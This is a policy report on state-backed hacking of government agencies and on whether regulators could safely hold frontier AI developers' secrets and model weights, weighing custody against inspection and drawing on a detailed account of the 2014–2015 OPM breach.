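# State-Backed Intrusions into Government Agencies and the Safety of Frontier Model Secrets

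## Company secrets in government hands, state hackers and security levels

State-backed intrusions are break-ins to computer networks by people working for a government as employees, contractors or suppliers. Civilian agencies are common targets, and they hold large stores of confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other non-public commercial material that companies have given them. Developers of frontier AI models, which are models at or near the most capable level of their time, may eventually give agencies their secrets too. Whether a regulator could keep those secrets safe depends a good deal on who is likely to try to steal them and how those people work.

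### What agencies hold, and on which networks

Companies disclose secrets to governments for several reasons. Licence applicants have to show that a product is safe, usually by explaining how it works. Inspectors copy records on site. Companies planning to merge give competition authorities their private assessments of rivals, and foreign investors describe themselves and their targets to screening officials. Bank supervisors read loan files. Firms that bid for research contracts describe methods they have not yet patented.

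A reactor designer that wants approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission files engineering reports and marks the passages that a competitor could exploit. Under the Commission's disclosure rules, it also submits an affidavit giving its reasons for secrecy and a public version with those passages removed. The full version goes into the Commission's ordinary electronic document system, which runs on an unclassified network and has access settings that limit which staff can open it.

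An agency's unclassified network is the one it uses every day for email and shared files, with links to the internet and outside suppliers, and its classified networks are separate. In *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements*, Young (2025), then director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), asked agencies for an additional email address, on a classified network, for their technology chiefs, because those officials need clearance to read intelligence about attackers' methods. Company files are rarely classified, because classification is for information whose release would damage national security, and releasing a loan book or a pump design seldom would.

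The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company secrets without authority, but it doesn't restrain foreign hackers. The main duty to guard against break-ins comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. As Young told agency heads, they must protect the information they collect in proportion to the harm that unauthorised access would cause. The agency judges how large that harm would be, although the company would bear most of it. The duty also covers systems that contractors run for the agency.

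Companies notice government breaches. Bloomberg's *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* (2025) counted three major hacks at the US Treasury in five years and described a deepening rift between the department and the banks it regulates. Two senior Republicans in Congress, Tim Scott and French Hill, had already protested about one of the hacks. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Demands Information on Cyber Breach at Treasury*, they pointed to the tax records, company ownership details and suspicious activity reports that Treasury holds. Banks file suspicious activity reports about customers who may be laundering money, on the understanding that nobody outside government will read them.

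### How state-backed intruders differ from criminals

The best-measured difference between state hackers and criminals is patience. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations into break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. One criminal gang often breaks in and passes the access to another, and the median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. A gang that wants a ransom eventually has to reveal itself, but spies do not, and they concentrated on keeping their access, often by staying on routers and other network equipment that security software does not monitor.

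States also have more people and money. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, reports that US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that testimony by a director of the FBI implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. Neither number is much help in judging a single operation. The money pays for preparation, above all for a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet learned of. Finding one in a widely used product is expensive, but a state can use it against many targets, so each further break-in costs little. Prompt updating does not protect against a flaw that has no fix. Kutscher estimates that attackers in 2025 were exploiting flaws on average seven days before the fix came out.

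Supplier compromise, in which an intruder reaches a target through a software or service company the target relies on, divides the two groups less sharply than one might expect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), asked 20 specialists which methods were feasible for which attackers. They thought even amateurs could get in through software suppliers. Tampering with hardware is harder for small groups because it takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers that they lack. States can do both, and can also use simpler methods. Kutscher attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures.

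### The stages of an intrusion and the time to discovery

Most intrusions for espionage go through entry, spread, search and exfiltration. Entry means gaining a first foothold. In Kutscher's figures, software flaws accounted for 32% of cases, deceptive phone calls for 11% and deceptive emails for only 6%. The first machine seldom holds what the intruder came for, so the intruder spreads by taking over more accounts and machines with wider rights. Search is the slow work of finding out which folders and mailboxes matter. Exfiltration is copying the data out. Young's definition specifies that the intruder does this without modifying or deleting the data, so the victim may have no reason to look for a theft.

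How many of these stages an intruder completes therefore depends on the time to discovery, the interval between first entry and the victim learning of it. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. The espionage tool BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some networks. Many organisations keep their activity logs for 90 days. With a median of 122 days, at least half of the espionage victims with that policy would have deleted the record of the entry before they discovered the intrusion. They could then not say how the intruder got in or be confident about what had been taken.

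These medians probably understate how long intruders go unnoticed, because they cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and then paid Mandiant to investigate. RAND stated that most advanced intruders persist for years, but its reference is a study of how long unpublished flaws last, which is a different quantity. The 122 days are therefore the firmer figure and are best taken as a minimum. In 48% of Mandiant's cases, the first evidence came from outside the victim's organization. In 2024, the US Treasury likewise learned of a break-in from BeyondTrust, the supplier whose service the intruder had used (Fortune, 2024).

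### Attribution and the "major incident"

Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an intrusion, varies in strength. The strongest is an official finding that a government issues under its own name. An indictment of particular officers is the boldest form, since prosecutors may have to prove it. Press reports that rest on unnamed officials are weaker. Much of the public first heard China blamed for the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel office, through such reports. Often there is no public attribution, and little can be inferred from its absence because investigators may not know who was responsible or the government may prefer not to say.

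Official findings can also give little detail. After the 2024 break-in, the Treasury Department told senators that "available indicators" pointed to a "China state-sponsored Advanced Persistent Threat (APT) actor". That statement does not identify the group or who made the judgement. Fortune describes an advanced persistent threat as an intruder who gets into a target and keeps that access undetected. The label matters because Treasury policy treats any intrusion by such an actor as a major incident.

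"Major incident" is a term of US law, and Congress left its definition to OMB. Under Young's guidance, an incident is major if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. An agency must tell OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian government's cyber defence agency, within an hour of deciding that an incident is major, even if it discovered the incident earlier. It must tell Congress and its own inspector general within seven days of that decision. The White House's list of OMB memoranda, which runs to June 2026, includes no newer edition of this yearly guidance.

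Under the definition, an agency must declare a major incident whenever somebody gains unauthorised access to the personal details of 100,000 people or more, but no comparable trigger exists for trade secrets. The loss of one company's file would count only if the agency thought the harm extended to the national interests on the list. Most firms' files would not meet that test, though a frontier AI developer's might well. The reporting rules also make no provision for telling the company.

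### Why a copy of a model is worth stealing

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights contain the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that price, the amount spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

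A thief who has the weights avoids the first expense and pays only the second. Besides computing power, the thief needs the model's architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, and RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it can't supervise a stolen copy this way. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has pointed out that such monitoring is harder when users hold the weights. A thief can also retrain the model for new purposes.

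The size of frontier model weights makes them easier to protect. They ran to terabytes in 2024, and that much data is easier to monitor and slower to move than a document. The developer's other secrets lack this protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind better models, and found that some of the most valuable fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. A stolen technique does not give the thief a working model, but a thief with enough computing power and skill can use it in every later model they build. Theft of techniques may be the more immediate problem for a regulator, since a description of a training method would fit easily into an ordinary company filing.

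### RAND's five security levels

RAND published its scale in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should withstand it. The definitions below are the ones Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in July 2026.

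| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
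| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 are both meant to stop leading states, but SL5 is for the targets those states want most. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND is also less confident about SL5. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" most of the attacks in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody, including AI companies, could yet achieve SL5, and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a first draft specification for data centres at that level, though a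 working site is still some way off.

The experts RAND consulted agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, SL4 and SL5 are informed estimates. So are the headcounts and budgets, which may already be out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that state-associated groups use AI tools in their cyber operations. If such tools let ten people do the work of a hundred, an OC3 group starts to resemble an OC4 group, at least in labour.

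RAND wrote the scale for AI developers, so applying it to a regulator takes some care, but a few of its requirements are government standards. SL4's roughly forty measures include FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Only SL5 requires protection equal to that for top secret compartmented information. An agency could therefore meet the strictest federal rules for unclassified cloud systems and still be well below SL4, the level designed to withstand a leading state's routine operations.

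RAND's list of 38 attack methods also includes targeting additional, less secure copies of the data. A thief who finds one can ignore the defences around the original. A regulator that kept a model's weights on its own systems would create such a copy unless its defences matched the developer's.

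## Three views on giving regulators frontier model secrets

People disagree about whether a regulator should have its own copy of frontier model secrets. Some would keep the secrets out of agencies altogether, because hackers keep breaking into agencies. Others think that a government able to guard nuclear secrets could guard model weights as well. Still others would send inspectors to the model, so that the regulator never keeps a copy on its own systems. Hardly anyone has argued any of these positions in full while writing about agencies holding AI secrets, so this section draws each one from writing on closely related subjects.

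### Keep the secrets out of agencies

An agency that collected secrets from all the developers would hold more than any single developer, and no developer could inspect or repair the agency's network. Once a foreign intelligence service has copied a file, nobody can take it back.

Signed versions of this argument are hard to find. The nearest from industry are comments on a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required developers to report on their work on large models, who owned and possessed the weights, and the cybersecurity measures protecting them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, saw value in the government having this information. The Bureau did not ask for the weights themselves, but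 a list of who has them and how they protect them would still help a thief.

SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members, came closest to an outright objection. It reminded the Bureau of "recent breaches affecting government-held information" and criticised the plan for companies to submit their answers by email. Encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does little to stop an intruder who can read the inbox. SIIA wanted the Bureau to ask for less information and keep the answers in an isolated system that restricts exfiltration. CCIA (2024), another trade association, supported the reporting effort but made similar requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for secure storage and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

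None of the three told the Bureau not to collect the information. Companies that sell to the government may prefer to ask an agency for better security rather than tell it they don't trust it. They may also have thought the risk was manageable for this kind of information.

A later U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, did cover model weights. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, it would let the Energy Department demand the code, training data and weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that refused would have to pay at least $1 million a day. Reason (2025) reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". His objection is to federal control over releases, and it would apply even if the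 Energy Department's systems were perfectly secure.

### "Keys Under Doormats" and how far it carries over

The clearest precedent for the case against collection is an argument about encryption. In 2015, the FBI's director and the British prime minister were pressing for access to encrypted messages. One way to provide such access is escrow, in which a trusted body keeps spare keys and uses them when the law allows. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists responded in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that police would want those keys at short notice, so the keyholder could not store them offline or split them among several people, as engineers normally do with their most valuable credentials. The keys would be kept in one place, within reach of a network, and anyone who stole them could read everything the police could.

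Honest keyholders would not solve this, because "cyberattacks on keyholders could easily result in catastrophic loss". In the recent OPM breach, for example, many federal agencies lost sensitive data at once because they had relied on one institution with insecure infrastructure. Byrne (2015) drew the same conclusion in *Object lesson*, a blog post from that July, and called the breach possibly the best example of "why we can't trust the government to backdoor our crypto".

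The point about concentration also applies to model secrets. The Bureau expected up to fifteen companies to fall under its 2024 rule, so an intruder could have taken from a single mailbox what they would otherwise have had to gather from fifteen networks. Abelson and colleagues' warning that if one government obtained keys, others would demand them applies too, and each regulator that kept a copy of the secrets would be another target. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office already has legal powers to request information from developers and to evaluate their models.

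The point about speed mostly doesn't apply, because a regulator testing a model before release can take days or weeks and can work on computers with no internet connection. It could use the precautions that Abelson and colleagues thought police access ruled out. Their worry about complexity is also weaker here. Escrow would have required hundreds of thousands of software developers to redesign their products, which would probably have introduced new flaws, whereas handing over a copy of a model doesn't change the product.

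Permanence is a mixed case. Many messaging systems have forward secrecy, which discards each key after use so that a later thief cannot read old messages. Escrow would have removed that protection. A regulator could get a similar benefit by deleting each model when testing finishes, so that an intruder would get only the models it held between the break-in and its discovery. But Mandiant's median time to discovery for espionage was 122 days, which could cover several releases.

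Key escrow and a regulator's copy of model weights differ most in the risk that exists beforehand. If only the two ends of a conversation hold its keys, escrow creates a new danger. A developer already keeps the weights on its servers, where spies can try to steal them, so the regulator's copy adds to an existing risk. Suppose that in a given year a state has a chance *p* of stealing a model from the developer and a chance *q* of stealing it from the regulator, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one theft is *p* + *q* − *pq*, so the regulator's copy adds *q*(1 − *p*).

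Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 20%. If the developer has poor security and *p* is 50%, the second copy raises the total risk from 50% to 60%. If the developer has excellent security and *p* is 2%, the total rises from 2% to almost 22%. So the 2015 argument gets stronger as developers' security improves. A regulator that forced developers to improve, and then kept their models on an ordinary agency network, would undo much of the reduction in risk.

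### Guard them as military secrets

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) argues that the state should take over much of the work of protecting these models. He thinks leading AI companies are more like private nuclear facilities than drug firms, and that asking them to hold off a determined state is "a recipe for failure". He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For the most dangerous models, he proposes a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets, with security clearances for staff and government audits of data centres.

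Government also knows more about the attackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that standards enforced by government offered the best prospect of defending against foreign states. Even under self-regulation, it said, the government could share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its personnel vetting and penetration testing, in which authorized hackers look for weaknesses.

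Both works are about protecting secrets where developers keep them, which doesn't establish that an agency should hold copies. Threat intelligence does not obviously support that conclusion either, because officials can warn a developer about an attacker without having the developer's model on their own machines. The regulator may not have the intelligence anyway, since spy agencies collect it and civilian officials need clearance to read it. The strictest option that Mitch and colleagues describe is also awkward because it would leave a civilian agency holding a description of every major developer's defences. Developers would submit security plans and quarterly risk reports to a new institute in the Commerce Department.

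Officials have nevertheless taken some steps towards this approach. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced in May that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments. Developers often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and losing those versions would presumably be worse than losing the public ones. In August the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies were taking part, and his remark does not necessarily mean the agency wants to hold the models itself.

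Supporters of compulsory disclosure have said little about how the government should protect the secrets it receives. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing but sets no rule for how the Energy Department must protect the code and weights. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, finds other gaps in the bill, such as the lack of any disclosure before training begins, but does not mention this one. The senators may have assumed the files would be safe because the department already protects nuclear weapons secrets. But that comparison holds only if the files are kept on a similarly secure network, and agencies mostly keep company files on unclassified networks.

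### Inspect without taking a copy

Access to a model can mean sampling its outputs, inspecting its parts, fine-tuning it (training it further) or modifying it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) draws these distinctions and also separates which parts of a model someone may see from who may see them. A regulator could have much of this access while the developer or a neutral host kept the only copy of the model, an arrangement known as inspection without custody.

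*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most developed version. Auditors would have "deep, secure access" to model internals, training processes, internal records and staff. Only some members of the team would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and an AI system might summarise material too secret even for them. There are precedents, since companies already let financial auditors and prospective buyers inspect their records on controlled terms. Ball, the critic of the Senate bill, is among the paper's many listed authors, so he evidently does not object to all close scrutiny, although authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

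The regulator's own security still matters under such a scheme, though less. Brundage and colleagues have private auditors in mind, but in some cases they would send regulators the full, unredacted audit reports, which would also be worth stealing because they describe a developer's weak points. Controlled access can also leak information. Kembery and colleagues note that users can sometimes use their access to one part of a model to extract information about another.

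The larger drawback is that inspectors without their own copy of the model can be less sure of what they are testing. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. An agency with its own copy would at least know which model it had tested, though that would not prove that the company was selling the same one.

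Inspection also leaves companies with one reason to hold back. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. If they fear enforcement, keeping the weights on their own premises won't reassure them much.

### Where the views part

Seven questions account for much of the disagreement. The first five are about evidence, but answering the last two partly means deciding what a regulator is for.

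1. Did intruders succeed because agencies neglected their security, or because the attackers were too strong? Abelson and colleagues blamed OPM's insecure infrastructure. If neglect was the main cause, a well-run agency could be trusted with more. If a leading state would have got in regardless, the safest agency is one with nothing to steal.

2. Do states go into agencies looking for company files? Abelson and colleagues feared that OPM's records would give foreign services leverage over government staff for years, a motive that has nothing to do with trade secrets. Spies who come for people and policy might ignore a pump design. They would be less likely to ignore a frontier model.

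3. Can an agency protect itself when its suppliers fail? In 2011 intruders stole from RSA, a security company, the seed keys behind the login tokens that it sold. A customer could have run its own network perfectly and still have been exposed.

4. Have government defences improved? The best-known argument against government custody uses a breach from 2015, and SIIA did not name the "recent breaches" it had in mind in 2024.

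5. Do companies do better? The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists Microsoft and US telecommunications companies alongside the State Department as victims of Chinese operations. Arnold quotes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI that compared the leading labs' security to Swiss cheese. The leakier the developers are, the less a regulator's copy adds to the total risk.

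6. What would regulators hold? Questionnaire answers, test results and weights differ enormously in value to a thief, and current US practice is hard to pin down. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the executive order of June 2026 on early access as putting a copy of each model in federal hands, while RUSI found no public account of what the access involves. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported that the administration had still not published its framework.

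7. Do regulators need a copy at all? They can test many abilities through the developer's own servers. Tests that draw on classified knowledge, for example about weapons, are harder to arrange, because either the model has to go to the government's secure site or the government's secrets have to go to the developer's.

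## The OPM breach and whether basic security would have stopped it

OPM kept federal employees' records and ran security clearance background checks for most agencies. In 2014 and 2015, intruders copied the results of those checks for 21.5 million people. The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the committee's Republican majority staff. OPM handed over documents so slowly that the committee issued a subpoena, and the committee's Democrats refused to support the finished report. The two parties agree on most of what happened but disagree about who was to blame and whether OPM could have stopped the breach.

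### Two intruders and four thefts

The earliest trace of the intruders dates from July 2012. According to The Register (2016), US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, warned OPM that year about malware on its servers. The next activity investigators could date was in November 2013.

On 20 March 2014, US-CERT told OPM that data was leaving its network. *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) reported that the transfers ran between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., and credited the government's own warning system, Einstein, with spotting them. But US-CERT's director, Ann Barron-DiCamillo, testified under oath in June 2015 that the tip came from an outside partner, according to testimony printed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2017). The intruder had taken manuals and security documents that described OPM's servers.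 Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, told the committee that some were out of date, but she agreed that a reader could learn from them how the agency's systems were built.

OPM watched this intruder for two months before expelling it, with help from the FBI and the NSA, to learn what the intruder was after. The House staff named the intruder Hacker X1. Krebs on Security (2016) describes what followed. X1 put keystroke-logging software on the computers of several database administrators, and OPM decided that X1 was getting too close to the background files. On 27 May, in a purge it called the "Big Bang", OPM reset administrators' passwords, replaced the accounts X1 had taken over and disconnected the affected machines. The next day the response team concluded that X1 was gone.

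By then another intruder, whom the House staff called Hacker X2, was also inside. X2 had logged in on 7 May with the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a company that carried out background investigations for OPM, and had installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. OPM was busy watching X1 and did not notice, and the purge left X2's access intact.

X2 reached the mainframe that held the background investigations on 23 June, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected Congressional Probe Concludes* (2016). The Cipher Brief reports that copying began on 3 July. In October X2 moved on to a data centre at the Interior Department, where OPM kept its personnel records.

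| What the intruders took | When | Days after the purge | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and security documents | By March 2014 | Before it | Some contractors, whose names were in the files |
| Background investigations | July to August 2014 | 37 (start) | 21.5 million |
| Personnel records | 15 December 2014 | 202 | About 4.2 million |
| Fingerprints | From 26 March 2015 | 303 | 5.6 million |

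All three of the large thefts therefore happened after OPM believed that it had cleared its network.

OPM discovered X2 on 15 April 2015, or possibly the next day. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee (2016), described the discovery in a letter. Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer in OPM's security centre, saw two servers sending signals to an unfamiliar address. The program responsible was posing as McAfee antivirus software, which OPM did not use, so Saulsbury was certain that it was malware. The discovery came 343 days after X2's first login, nearly three times the median time to discovery that Mandiant reported for espionage in 2025.

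The majority staff thought X1 probably belonged to a group called Axiom and X2 to another called Deep Panda, because the malware and methods resembled those in earlier hacks. Security companies link both groups to China. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said the report did not try to identify a country. PBS reported in June 2015 that the US government had "moderate confidence" that China was involved, and that China denied it.

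### Why nobody knows the full loss

The numbers in the table overlap, so adding them up would count many people twice. The 5.6 million people whose fingerprints X2 took are among the 21.5 million, and some of those with stolen personnel records had also been through a background check. Of the 21.5 million, 19.7 million had applied for a check, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and others in their households. An applicant's file could include drug use, debts, visits to a psychiatrist and the names of foreign friends.

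The files even exposed CIA officers, who were missing from them because the CIA ran its own background checks. Anyone who compared OPM's records with the staff list of an American embassy could guess who worked for the CIA. Krebs on Security, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing for this reason.

OPM needed months to count the victims. On 24 June 2015, ten weeks after the discovery, its director, Katherine Archuleta, still could not tell the committee how many people's background files were involved. The way OPM stored its records made counting difficult, but a worse problem was the lack of logs, the automatic records of who connects to a system and what they move. OPM began logging traffic into and out of the background-check system only in March 2014, after it learned about the stolen manuals. In Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says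 OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), a committee staffer compared logs to security cameras and said there was no tape for about 17 months after July 2012. The majority staff concluded that the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the intruders took, so the table is best read as a minimum.

Poor logs also make it easy to offer reassurance without evidence. In July 2014 Archuleta told a television interviewer that "There was no information that was lost" in the intrusion OPM had found that March. She later told the committee she had meant personal information. Even that narrower claim could cover only the period for which OPM had records.

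US-CERT found that intruders had been in KeyPoint's own network since the autumn of 2013, but KeyPoint had also kept too few logs to show how they got in. The intruders could have reached the personal details of about 27,000 people, and US-CERT could not tell whether they had copied the data. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, told the committee there was no evidence of exfiltration. That is true, but with so few logs, exfiltration might have left no evidence. Barron-DiCamillo said that organisations often keep too few logs because a network can produce millions of records a day and storing them costs money.

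### Warnings, authorisations and passwords

OPM's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had warned since 2005 that the agency's data was vulnerable to hackers. In November 2014, he recommended that Archuleta consider shutting down 11 of OPM's 47 main systems because they had no valid authorisation, which is a formal decision, based on a security assessment, that a system is safe enough to run. Infosecurity Magazine reported that key systems the intruders compromised had been running without an assessment. According to GCN (2016), the inspector general was still complaining about unmet requirements in November 2015, months after the breach became public.

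Archuleta left the systems on. She testified that shutting them down would have stopped payments to retired employees and delayed new clearances. The Washington Times (2015) reported that she also argued the breach had probably begun before the advice arrived. She was right about the background files, which X2 had finished copying by August. But X2 had not yet copied the fingerprints and personnel records in November, and a shutdown might have saved some of them, although X2 had reached the Interior Department's data centre by then.

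But a valid authorisation did not make a network safe. KeyPoint held current authorisations from OPM and the Department of Homeland Security throughout. So did USIS, another company that did background checks for OPM. OPM reviewed USIS's security plans in 2014 and visited its site that May. The following month USIS found intruders in its network.

OPM's login security was a clearer failure. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, usually a card or a code, so that a stolen password is not enough. The White House's budget office already required federal agencies to use it, but 99% of OPM's users could log in with a password alone. OPM introduced two-factor login for remote connections in early 2015, and US-CERT found that this had kept X2 from getting back in.

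The dates don't fit that finding neatly. X2 started stealing fingerprint data on 26 March 2015, and its malware was still contacting its controllers in mid-April. The new login rules may have taken effect only after the fingerprint data was stolen, or X2 may have kept using malware that was already installed and didn't need to log in. In the second case, two-factor login would have been much better at keeping X2 out in 2014 than at removing it in 2015.

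OPM also spent very little on security, at $7 million a year from 2013 to 2015 according to the majority staff's figures. In 2015 this was the lowest of 24 agencies, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent $25 million and the Treasury $271 million. These totals are not adjusted for agency size, and the Treasury's later breaches suggest that a big budget is not enough. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) cited research from the Mercatus Center, a think tank, which found that breaches across the government had kept increasing as spending rose.

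### Whether the theft was preventable

The House Oversight Committee stated flatly in the summary of findings accompanying its report that the breach "was preventable". In the report's text, its staff wrote that basic controls and quicker use of new tools could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated the theft". That is a much weaker claim, because a delay might only have meant that the attackers took the files in 2015 rather than 2014.

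The best evidence for the strong version is X2's login on 7 May 2014 with a KeyPoint employee's credentials. If OPM had also required a smart card, X2 would have needed another way in. The same judgement appears in ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

OPM's security staff had also asked for better tools. After March 2014 their director, Jeff Wagner, recommended malware detection software from the security company Cylance. SecurityWeek reported that OPM's leaders did not deploy it until after they had found X2. Cylance's chief executive said the software found more than 2,000 pieces of malware once OPM installed it on 13,000 machines. He had a commercial interest in promoting it, but nobody seems to have disputed the number.

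Other remedies proposed at the time look less useful. Members of Congress were angry that OPM had not encrypted its files. Archuleta answered that the intruders had stolen the accounts of privileged users and could have used that access to decrypt the data anyway. Replacing old equipment might not have helped, since the inspector general confirmed that some of the hacked systems were new. Expelling X1 sooner might not have helped either, because X2's stolen password would still have worked.

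In *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), the House Oversight Committee's Democratic minority described a "well-planned campaign" against OPM and its contractors, and blamed weak security requirements in federal contracts. They pointed out that no intelligence agency had detected the attackers and that OPM had caught them with its own tools. They also defended Seymour, who had bought those tools. She resigned in February 2016, after Chaffetz had called for her to resign at least five times.

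Some of this is persuasive. Barron-DiCamillo, who had no obvious reason to protect OPM, testified that its networks in May 2014 were "not unlike" those of similar agencies and that there was "no silver bullet" against a sophisticated attacker. The point about contractors is also sound, but it does not excuse OPM, which decided how much access a contractor's password gave. The praise for OPM's tools also counts against the agency, because one of the tools that worked was the one Wagner had wanted a year earlier.

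Whether basic security would have stopped the breach depends heavily on how skilled the attackers were, and the public evidence on that is mixed. They were patient, they used a contractor's account to hide their activity, and they kept their access through a purge that several agencies had helped to plan. Commercial antivirus software could not detect the malware they left at KeyPoint, but KeyPoint concluded that the malware had not worked properly, perhaps because the attackers had installed it incorrectly. At OPM they disguised their program as a product the agency didn't use. They also registered one of their internet addresses to Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name, which an engineer tracing the traffic recognised as an alias.

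Democratic staff cited the hack of the health insurer Anthem as another sign of the same attackers' abilities, according to CIAB's *House Report on OPM Breach Reveals Two Findings*. But Dark Reading reports that the majority staff had traced the Anthem hack to a different group. On RAND's scale, all this looks more like a leading state's standard operation (OC4) than one of its rare top-priority operations, although the government has kept some of the evidence classified.

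A state can also keep trying. If basic security had cut the chance of any one attempt succeeding from 50% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would have fallen from 97% to 41%. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because intruders learn from each failure and defenders sometimes do. But the example shows how both parties could be partly right. The Republicans' word "preventable" fits the login of 7 May, which a card reader would very probably have stopped, while the Democrats' word "campaign" fits an adversary that had already got into OPM and two of its contractors and was unlikely to give up after one failed login. Basic security would have given OPM more time, and how much that helped would have depended on whether OPM used it to find the intruders.

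Basic security can also be expensive. Barron-DiCamillo estimated that the improvements her team recommended to USIS would have cost $30 million to $50 million, several times what OPM spent on security in a year.

### What carries over to an AI regulator

OPM's files went back to the mid-1980s and included unsuccessful applicants for federal jobs. At the June 2015 hearing, Chaffetz asked why the files of people OPM was not currently investigating were on the network at all. Removing them would have reduced the loss however X2 got in, whereas better login security could have helped only against some methods of entry. This is another reason for a regulator to delete each model after testing, and it applies to company filings too. The regulator would also need to consider where to store them until then. X2 took the personnel records from another department's building, so an agency that uses a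 shared government data centre relies partly on its neighbours' security.

Contractors would be a problem for a regulator too. Few agencies employ enough AI specialists to test frontier models on their own, and outside testers would need accounts on the agency's systems, just as KeyPoint's investigators needed accounts at OPM. An intruder who steals one of those accounts looks like a legitimate user.

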